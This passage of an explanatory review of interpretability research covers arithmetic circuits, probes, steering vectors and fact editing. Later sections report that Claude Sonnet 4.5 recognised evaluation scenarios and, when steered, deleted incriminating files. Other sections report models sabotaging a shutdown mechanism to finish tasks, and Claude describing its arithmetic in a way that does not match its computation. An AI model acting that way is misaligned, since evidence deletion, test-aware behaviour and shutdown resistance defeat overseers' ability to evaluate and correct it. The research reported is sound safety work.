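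In the example with p = 7, both 5 + 4 and 3 + 6 equal 2. On the circle with k = 1, this factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6. On the circle with k = 2, it is 0.62 for 5 + 4 and 0.90 for 3 + 6. A network can therefore use several circles, so that a pair with a small factor on one has a larger factor on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their Pizza network, it answered 32.8 per cent of the questions correctly, and with three circles it answered 91.4 per cent correctly.

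With single circles isolated in this network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, against about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Someone who didn't know about the Pizza might have accepted the Clock at 75 per cent. They would have had a coherent account of the network that was wrong about how its parts work together, and no reason to expect the network to have trouble with opposite numbers.

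The evidence could settle this case because the two methods make different predictions, unlike cases where several explanations fit one network equally well. But an explanation of one network may not apply to another, even if both give the same answers. Zhong and colleagues found that modest changes to a network's width or to the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once, and others used methods that don't involve circles at all.

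### Falling short at 432 parameters

Nanda and colleagues say they "fully reverse engineer" the addition algorithm in a network with over 200,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers, while the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can't yet fully explain a network with 432. This is mostly because they mean different things by "fully". ARC uses an unusually strict definition in *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks it released in January 2026.

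For ARC, explaining a network means deducing from its weights how well it performs. Testing the network on thousands of random inputs also shows how well it performs, but doesn't explain why. ARC judges a deduction in two ways. The practical one is to check whether it estimates the network's accuracy as closely as random testing does with the same amount of computation.

The stricter one, surprise accounting, counts, in bits, everything an explanation leaves to coincidence. This includes each check in the explanation that could easily have come out differently, and anything the complete explanation leaves surprising about the network's accuracy. Training selects one set of weights from many, and that selection can also be measured in bits. ARC says people fully understand a network when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits in that selection.

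The networks that ARC discusses take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. The smallest has 10 parameters, takes two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC derived this error rate from the weights. The total surprise of its explanation is about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the amount of selection that training did.

The analysis also showed how to choose weights by hand for a version that is always right. After reading x and then y, this version holds two internal numbers, y − x and x − y, with negative values replaced by zero. For the list 3, 5, they are 2 and 0. The first is positive, so y is larger and the second-largest number is in the first position.

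ARC says it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers. It has also studied a network with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time, and has worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. The researchers extended the same idea to build a better network by hand, with 22 neurons and 99 per cent accuracy. But most of the other neurons in the original are densely connected, and nobody has matched them to anything in the handmade version. The descriptions are also approximate, and the errors grow as the researchers move to more complex neurons.

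ARC's standard exposes gaps that a good explanation of some of the parts can hide. If an account of the 432-parameter network can't explain why it fails on nearly 5 per cent of lists, it is missing something about how the network works, and those failures may be what its users most need to know about. Still, for many purposes the standard seems to have little to do with understanding. People can understand how a watch works without being able to calculate how many seconds it will lose in a week.

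A method can also make progress on the practical measure without explaining anything in terms that people could use. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that tracks how the weights of a simple kind of network transform the whole range of possible inputs. It beats random testing, but these networks have random weights and have learned nothing. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". An ability theorist could welcome the predictions such a method provides and still question whether anyone would understand the network as a result.

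### Networks with most of the connections missing

If dense connections make networks hard to understand, developers could train networks with fewer connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models that write Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

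They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it, freezing every other part at its average activation. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall error.

In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit that does this has 12 parts and 9 connections, and each connection is a single weight that anyone can look up. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the place where the text should end, where it determines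 which mark the model writes.

The model still does the task when everything outside a circuit is ablated, but does it much worse when only the circuit is ablated.

More impressively, one of the circuits let the researchers predict mistakes. A Python list starts with an opening bracket, and a list nested inside another starts with a second one, so the model has to close either one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that it chooses by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. This average falls as the text gets longer. Two brackets in 10 pieces of text give 0.2, but two in 100 give only 0.02. So the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It should also mistake a flat list for a nested one if a stray opening bracket comes earlier, for example in a comment. It made both mistakes. Long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability, in which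 the researchers had not found the circuit.

A probe might have learned to flag these mistakes, but only after someone had collected examples. Gao and colleagues knew where to look because they knew how the parts of the circuit worked together. Dora's wiring diagram gave her the same kind of advantage over Ben's list of switches.

The results are less complete than the diagrams suggest. The researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, and chose them because they looked simple. They describe the parts of the third, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set, as only partially interpretable. Their circuits also don't fully pass a test called causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that an explanation treats as equivalent and gives the parts it treats as irrelevant other values they normally take. If the explanation is right, the network's behavior shouldn't change. This test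 is stricter than freezing a part at its average, which doesn't show what would happen if the part varied.

Sparse models also need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The researchers hope instead to learn from small sparse models what to look for in large ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for single or double quotation marks and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. This suggests that the two models represent quotation marks in corresponding ways, but doesn't yet show that they share a circuit.

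Explaining circuits separately also leaves out how they fit together, because the same weight may have a different function in each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) addresses this by trying to explain single weights. It reports success for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. If those explanations hold across tasks, researchers could use them to connect the circuits.

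### Months and sums in Llama

Llama-3.1-8B is an ordinary language model with about eight billion parameters. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that it answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as if the question were about ordinary numbers, and then converting 14 into February. Earlier researchers had found that models like Llama arrange the months in a circle, so one might have expected it to move halfway round that circle, given what small networks do with circles.

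They located the addition in the 18th layer and tested the idea by patching. When they put the activations that carry the sum in "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they patched from questions about months into sums, the model never answered with a month, and it gave the expected number more than 60 per cent of the time. That figure includes answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114 for 14, which were surprisingly common.

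The patches also distinguished 9 from 21, even though both lead to September. A mechanism that moved around a circle of twelve months would have lost that difference, so this is strong evidence against it.

Llama does use circles, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit the decimal system rather than the calendar. For a sum of 14, the circle with period 2 represents that the sum is even, the one with period 10 represents that its last digit is 4, and those with longer periods narrow down its size. Feucht and colleagues traced most of this work to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86 per cent. Two of the 28 neurons handle whether the sum is odd or even, and removing only these made the model more likely to give a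 neighbouring answer, as the account implies.

Llama uses the same neurons for sums, months, weekdays and hours, so this account connects behaviours that look different from outside. The engineers at the clothing chain wanted the same kind of connection when they asked whether the France feature also affected prices. The account also helps explain some of the model's mistakes. Llama often gets the answer wrong when it falls in a later year, as with twenty months after October. Patching from questions it had answered wrongly still produced the correct sum 63 per cent of the time, so in many of these cases the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

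Feucht and colleagues explain how Llama gets to 14, but they did not study how it converts 14 to February. They also left out questions that count backwards, and they don't assume that other models work the same way. When they steered the model by changing its position on the circles, they had to amplify the signal to ten times its usual strength, which suggests that the later layers depend on more than these circles.

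*The Shape of Addition* (2026) takes a different approach to mistakes, looking at sums of several numbers. Its map of a language model's activations has a region for each digit, and errors are common between these regions. The map helps identify answers at risk of being wrong, but it does not yet explain how the model computes the activations.

### 36 + 59 in Claude

Researchers at Anthropic have attempted the broadest explanations, using attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) introduced the method, which replaces part of the model with a more legible stand-in. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a stand-in with 30 million features.

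When the model adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. If this account is right, the model's wrong answers to such sums should often be off by exactly ten, because a poor estimate would still leave the last digit correct.

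Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. But the graph for this longer conversation showed the same two paths as before, and no carrying. This mismatch is not surprising, because the model learned to do sums and to describe them in separate parts of its training. Someone who relied on its description would have a plausible and familiar account that did not match the computation.

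The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text with no obvious connection to sums, including a list of scientific references. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. The feature was active just before the model predicted that year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. The feature therefore does the same job in a very different setting, and someone who knows that job can predict the effect of changing it.

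Lindsey and colleagues also studied something close to the clothing chain's problem. They asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that much of the circuit was common to all three languages. A separate group of features represented which language the text was in. When they swapped those features for another language's, the model gave the same answer in that language. They could also keep the language and change the question, for instance by replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms. These results are much more informative than a steering vector that happens to stop French replies, because they separate the choice of language from everything else that goes into the answer.

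But the graphs leave out a great deal, even for a single prompt. The stand-in doesn't reproduce the model's activations exactly, so the researchers add "error nodes" to make up the difference, but nobody can say what these nodes represent. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. In the language example, the link from "opposite" to "large" runs partly through attention, so the graph misses one of the most important steps.

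Because the graphs describe the stand-in, Lindsey and colleagues treat them as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the model itself. Some successes in these tests are weak evidence. The intervention method guarantees that some effects inside the model will match the graph, so they give the most weight to changes in the model's final answers. Some interventions also needed unnaturally strong signals, such as six times the normal activation to replace opposites with synonyms.

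The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those they think they have found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Each graph also covers only one prompt. The researchers can look for the same features elsewhere, as they did with *Polymer*, but each time they have to work out how the model recognised that it should add, and they leave that question open.

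The missing parts may include other routes to the same answer. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But they also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that works alongside the two-step route.

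Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this is typical of language models. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for one another. The jurors vary in ability, and if some had stayed at home, others would have done their share. The paper is mainly about whether models understand things, but its point also affects people trying to understand models. If several groups of mechanisms can each produce an answer, a researcher who removes them one at a time may make Ben's mistake with the switches. An accurate account of a single route can still be a poor guide to what the model will do when that route fails.

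## How far can a model be predicted and steered without an account of its mechanism?

People can predict and change a model's behavior with probes, steering vectors or a reworded prompt, without tracing the computation behind it. The test of these methods is how well they keep working when the inputs, the wording or the model change, much as Woodward judges an explanation by the range of changes it covers.

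### How to make a vector and a probe

Both tools start from labelled examples. To make their steering vector, the clothing chain's engineers recorded activations at one layer and one position, such as the last word before the reply, and subtracted the average before English replies from the average before French ones. The two groups of messages should otherwise be as alike as possible. The engineers then tried subtracting the vector at several layers and strengths while the chatbot answered new messages, and kept the combination that worked best.

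Suppose, unrealistically, that the layer has only two activations, and that the engineers recorded these values.

| | Informal message | Formal message | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| French reply | (5, 1) | (9, 5) | (7, 3) |
| English reply | (1, 1) | (5, 5) | (3, 3) |

The vector is (7, 3) − (3, 3) = (4, 0). If the engineers subtract it from (5, 1), they get (1, 1), which is what an informal message with an English reply produces.

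A probe uses the same records. It multiplies each activation in h by a weight in w, adds up the products and an offset b, and turns the sum s = w·h + b into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training automatically adjusts w and b to make this probability high for the French examples and low for the English ones. The engineers then test the probe on messages they kept out of training. Here the first activation alone can't separate the two languages, because it is 5 in one French case and one English case. But w = (1, −1) with b = −2 gives a sum of 2 for both French cases and −2 for both English ones, or probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

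Using the second activation to correct for formality makes the probe a better detector, but its weights would make a worse steering vector. Subtracting 2w, which is (2, −2), from (5, 1) gives (3, 3). The probe now predicts English, but the second activation has risen from 1 to 3, so the reply may also become more formal.

The engineers could make both tools without knowing that the second activation tracks formality, which parts of the network produced these numbers, or what later layers do with them. They need only examples, labels and a way to check the results. According to Barez and colleagues, probes made this way became popular between about 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to show that a layer's activations contained information such as the length of a sentence or the grammatical category of a word.

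### Good detectors, poor levers

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these tools with simpler alternatives on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. In the detection test, each method had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gets 0.5.

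In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its reply. Another language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering (out of 2) |
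|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
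| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |

Simple vectors had an average steering score of 0.239. A reply with no zeros scores at least 1, so at least three-quarters of the replies got a zero for something. Stronger steering did not solve this, because it made every method worse at following instructions. Prompting scored much higher, rising from about 0.7 on the smaller model to almost 1.1 on the larger one, while the simple vectors did not improve.

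The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering the model, as one would expect if probes often use information unrelated to the concept. Its detection score is also less impressive given that a program that counted words, without using the model's internal activity, did nearly as well (last row of the table). Wu and colleagues attribute the program's score to statistical quirks in the texts, which a language model had written.

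In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly reversed the poor result for sparse autoencoders. They suspected that the features' original labels, which came from automated tools, were wrong. They made new labels from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to the tags that best predicted when each feature was active, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. For several sites, these features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in the original test, though not as well as prompting.

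This shows that some features steer the model better than *AxBench* suggested, but perhaps not that a typical one does. Wu and colleagues had also tried choosing features with labelled examples, and it didn't improve their steering. The results may differ partly because Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept on their list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any topic without a good match. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend the method for products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for checking what a feature stands for. For example, if strengthening a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model talk about baseball, the label is probably right.

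### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

Many researchers expected probes that use sparse autoencoder features to have an advantage over ordinary probes when the inputs changed. An ordinary probe can use any pattern in the activations, including coincidental ones in its training examples. A probe limited to a few features with recognisable meanings seemed more likely to detect the intended property, and so to keep working on different inputs.

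*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Being able to choose between ordinary probes and probes built on sparse autoencoders gave no benefit on average over having only the ordinary ones, even with few examples or with many more of one kind than the other. For wrongly labelled examples, the study compared one probe of each type directly, and the ordinary one was again at least as good on average. Ordinary probes also generally did better when the inputs in eight of the tasks were changed, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

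Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a task that matters more for safety. They trained probes to recognise requests with harmful intent, then tested them on requests from other sources. Some of these contained kinds of "jailbreak" (text added to trick a model into complying) that had not appeared in training. The team also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for instance by asking the model only to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals. The ordinary probe scored 0.999 out of 1. Probes that used a small number of sparse autoencoder features did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of request but worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Partly because of this result, the team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders.

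Smith and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, or the autoencoder may have missed some that matter. Some information was certainly missing, because an ordinary probe did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations than on the originals. They also question whether their prediction was reasonable, since a sparse autoencoder can have features for accidental patterns as well as for the property people care about.

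The simplest probe worked on the widest range of inputs, although nobody could say what it was detecting, so anyone who wanted to use it on requests in Welsh would have to test it on them first.

The sparse autoencoder did also help the team find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks, and the team then found that only the harmless examples included questions. A probe that had learned to treat questions as harmless would have passed the first test but missed harmful requests phrased as questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before training the probes they reported, so the ordinary probe's excellent score depends partly on their understanding of what an earlier probe might have learned. But they may not have needed a sparse autoencoder to find these differences. Kantamneni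 and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the texts that ordinary probes responded to most strongly.

### When steering backfires

Steering can work on average and still have the opposite of the intended effect in many cases. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) made steering vectors for 36 behaviours and attitudes in a version of Meta's Llama 2. Each test question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. The vectors made that answer more likely on average, but for about a third of the questions they made it less likely. The share ranged from 3 per cent for some behaviours to 50 per cent for others.

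To see how this can happen, suppose the engineers have four matched pairs of messages and record the difference in activations within each pair.

| | Differences within the four pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | (2, 1), (2, −1), (3, 0), (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Inconsistent | (5, 1), (5, −1), (−1, 2), (−1, −2) | (2, 0) |

The steering vector is the same in both rows, but in the second row two of the four differences point partly the other way, so the vector may well have the opposite effect on messages like those. Braun and colleagues found that behaviours with consistent differences were easier to steer and had fewer reversals. Engineers can therefore get some warning of failure from the examples they used to make the vector, without knowing the mechanism.

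Braun and colleagues also varied the prompts they used to make the vectors. The resulting vectors worked about equally well, although some pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.07 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). Engineers who find a vector that works therefore can't assume it is the model's own representation of the behaviour.

These tests covered one fairly old model and only multiple-choice questions, but other work supports their findings. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments by Daniel Tan and colleagues on two models. Steering had weaker effects when the researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. It carried over best to new prompts when the model already showed the desired behaviour without it, which is when people need it least.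 Some apparent failures occurred because the models tended to prefer certain answers, such as "A" over "B", whatever the question.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts steering failures by the accompanying activation pattern. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90 per cent of failures across groups of tests, the activations already pointed away from the steering direction. The study interprets this as a sign that the model did not represent the concept for that prompt, so stronger steering would not be the right remedy. In another type, the network was so sensitive to small changes that steering had almost no useful effect.

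Checks like these make steering safer to use by helping people predict where it will fail. They are also a small step towards an account of the mechanism, since they describe a property of the network that successful steering depends on. But they don't explain why the network represents one behaviour consistently and another inconsistently.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Steering has nevertheless helped to answer an important question about Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model. Before releasing it in 2025, Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model behaved unethically in none of them, compared with about 11 per cent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. But in more than 80 per cent of cases, the new model's reply mentioned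 that the scenario might be a test, so it was unclear whether the model would behave as well when it didn't recognise one.

Anthropic's researchers tested this by weakening whatever in the network represented the recognition. They made four vectors from pairs of short prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They took ten more from sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They then subtracted one vector at a time from the model's activations at every word.

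All fourteen vectors made the model mention tests less often. Misconduct stayed at zero with some vectors, rose to between 1 and 5 per cent with most of the others, and peaked at 8 or 9 per cent. In one scenario the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the incriminating files. As a control, the researchers also subtracted ten random features at the same strength, and the model never misbehaved. This makes it unlikely that the misconduct came merely from disturbing the model strongly enough.

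The original score of zero therefore probably made the model look better behaved than it would be when it didn't suspect a test. Anthropic could reach this conclusion without identifying a circuit, but the behaviour alone would have been much weaker evidence for it. The 8 per cent figure is the highest of fourteen results, and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the steering to make its effects easier to see, so it is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

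The experiment also did not show how recognising a test leads to better behaviour, and Anthropic writes that it does "not yet understand the underlying mechanisms". Recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. Or the vectors might represent both good behaviour and the recognition of tests, although nothing in the prompts or feature labels suggests this. The reply that deleted the files lacked the deliberation that usually comes before misconduct, so steering might instead have impaired the model's reasoning. In unsteered replies from an earlier version of the model, four of the features only weakly predicted which ones were misaligned, so most of the variation must have had other causes.

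Without knowing the mechanism, nobody could be sure where else the effect would appear. In scenarios about sabotaging research, the same approach raised misconduct from zero to only a few per cent, and in scenarios about financial crime it stayed at zero. The effect changed again with the next model. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that when Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.5 in this way, it mentioned tests less often but its misbehaviour barely increased.

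This result may mean that Opus 4.5 behaves well whether or not it detects a test. Hua guesses that it relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave because Anthropic had stopped training its models on scenarios that resembled the tests. But the steering may have stopped the model from mentioning tests without stopping it from recognising them, in which case nobody yet knows how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one. An account of how the model gets from recognising a test to choosing an action could distinguish between these explanations. The problem remains with the later Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

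### Asking a model to shut down

Sometimes researchers can explain puzzling behaviour without working with a model's activations. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, found that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism so they can finish a set of maths problems. One possible explanation was that the models had something like a drive to survive.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a similar set-up, the model had to run a command to get each problem, and after the third it was warned that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted any response other than running the command immediately as non-compliance, even if the model only tried to save its answers first. They ran each version 1,000 times.

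| What the model was told | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe and replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The researchers got the idea for the third version from the reasoning the model writes before it acts. Whenever it failed to comply with the second version, it had written that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. This suggested that it had two conflicting instructions and no way to rank them. Its written reasoning could have been misleading, as Claude's description of its own arithmetic was, but the researchers could test this explanation without trusting it. If the conflict was the cause, ranking the instructions or removing the conflict should end the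 resistance, and both did.

The third version also told the model to keep running the command, because the model had sometimes stopped without doing anything, apparently treating that as compliance. Some of the improvement from 84 to 100 per cent may therefore have come from correcting this misinterpretation.

This explanation is more than a rule for predicting the behaviour, although it doesn't describe the network's parts. It connects the resistance to the unfinished task, and it led to a correct prediction about what would happen if the shutdown came later. An account can evidently have some of the connections that coherence theorists ask for without being mechanistic.

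It is less certain how widely clearer instructions work. Google DeepMind's wording also ended shutdown resistance in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. But Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* reports that clearer instructions reduced the resistance without ending it, even when they put the shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and also found that it worked less well than its own. The difference suggests that models are very sensitive to phrasing, but it doesn't explain which phrases work or why.

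Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that the models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it came from the user. If models resisted only because they didn't know which instruction had priority, one would expect them to obey more often when it was in the system prompt.

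Google DeepMind claims only that this set-up is poor evidence of a drive to survive, and its experiments support that well. One critic objected in the comments that the models may still reason that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, and merely give more weight to a clear instruction. If so, developers would have to anticipate every other obstacle a model might try to remove, and write an instruction for each.

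## Does knowing where a mechanism lies tell us how to change the behaviour?

People can often change a model's behaviour without knowing its mechanism, but knowing where the mechanism is should help them do it better. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) states the assumption behind this expectation, which is that if a circuit really causes a behaviour, changing the circuit should change the behaviour predictably. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption most thoroughly on simple facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

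### Finding a fact and rewriting it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where facts are stored in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of patching that runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record its activations.
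2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that stand for "Space Needle", so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back the clean activations at one layer and one word.

If the third run makes "Seattle" much more likely than the second, the restored activations carry something the answer depends on. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one middle layer at the end of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layers' feed-forward steps, which process each word separately, and little came from attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that these steps take in a subject's name and output what the model has learned about that subject, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence.

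They tested this by rewriting facts with ROME, an editing method that treats one matrix W in a feed-forward step as a lookup table from keys to values. Suppose the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), the key for Big Ben is (0, 1), and the columns of W are (2, 0), which stands for Seattle, and (0, 3), which stands for London. Multiplying W by a key picks out one column, so replacing the first column with the value for Paris changes the Space Needle's stored location and leaves Big Ben's alone. Real keys overlap, so ROME changes W to W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where k is the key being edited, Λ is a multiple of the gap between the new value and the old one, and C records how the keys for other text overlap. This gives k its new value while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

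On one standard test, 99.8 per cent of ROME's edits produced the new answer. Meng and colleagues wrote that inserting facts this way, without damaging others, "would demonstrate fine-grained understanding of the association-storage mechanisms".

### A map that didn't help

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit to that fact should work best in the layers where tracing found it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, already knew. They traced each fact, then used the editing method ROME to replace it with a falsehood at various layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved. Raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, for example, scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

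At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the scores each kind of information explained.

| Information used | Variation in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
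| Both | 94.8% |

The choice of layer probably explains so much of the variation in success mainly because edits to the last layer fail. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested, which left little variation for tracing to explain. This still counts against using tracing as a guide to where to edit, because edits worked almost as well in layers where tracing had found nothing. They got similar results with another model, other editing methods and other measures of success.

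They also tried to make the editing task more like tracing. They erased facts, strengthened them, and trained the model to give the right answer even with noise added to the subject's name, as in tracing. Tracing results best predicted editing success in the task with noisy names, but they explained only about 3 per cent of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

A likely reason is that each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which later layers read. A large enough addition at one layer can override what several others contribute. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." (Meng and colleagues had themselves guessed that any of the middle layers could hold any fact.) On this view, tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the network, which may not be the best place to intervene.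 Hase and colleagues still see some value in tracing, because it drew attention to the end of the subject's name, where ROME works better, on average, than at other words.

The opposite inference, from a successful edit to a location, is no safer. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated an experiment in which probes had picked out 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention steps, as the place where it represents truthfulness. Steering at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while steering at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. But the steering vectors were crude, and when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit at each set of heads, the random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training the whole model. They also tested 24 random heads one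 at a time and found five where editing that head alone was enough, so a successful edit at one head is poor evidence that truthfulness is located only there.

### Facts that follow from other facts

An edit can also correct the answer to one question without correcting the answers to related questions. Suppose the clothing chain moves its head office from Leeds to Cardiff and the engineers edit the chatbot accordingly. The chatbot now tells customers that the office is in Cardiff, but it may still say that the office is in England rather than Wales.

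Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, developed six tests for such consequences. One of their examples is an edit that gives the musician Prince a sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| What they test | What the model should say after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Facts about the new sibling | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
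| Questions that lead to Prince | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Other names | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe |
| Facts to keep | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Unrelated facts | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions the model could answer beforehand. Even so, ROME and two other editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 per cent. The edits nearly always carried over to other names for the same person. They did much worse on logical consequences, where ROME scored 53.8 per cent on GPT-J for randomly chosen facts and 5.5 per cent for facts about popular subjects, which have more facts attached to them. In a sample of ROME's failures, the models kept their old answer in only about a quarter of cases. More often they gave another wrong answer or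 some equivalent of "unknown", so the edits had disturbed the neighbouring facts without correcting them.

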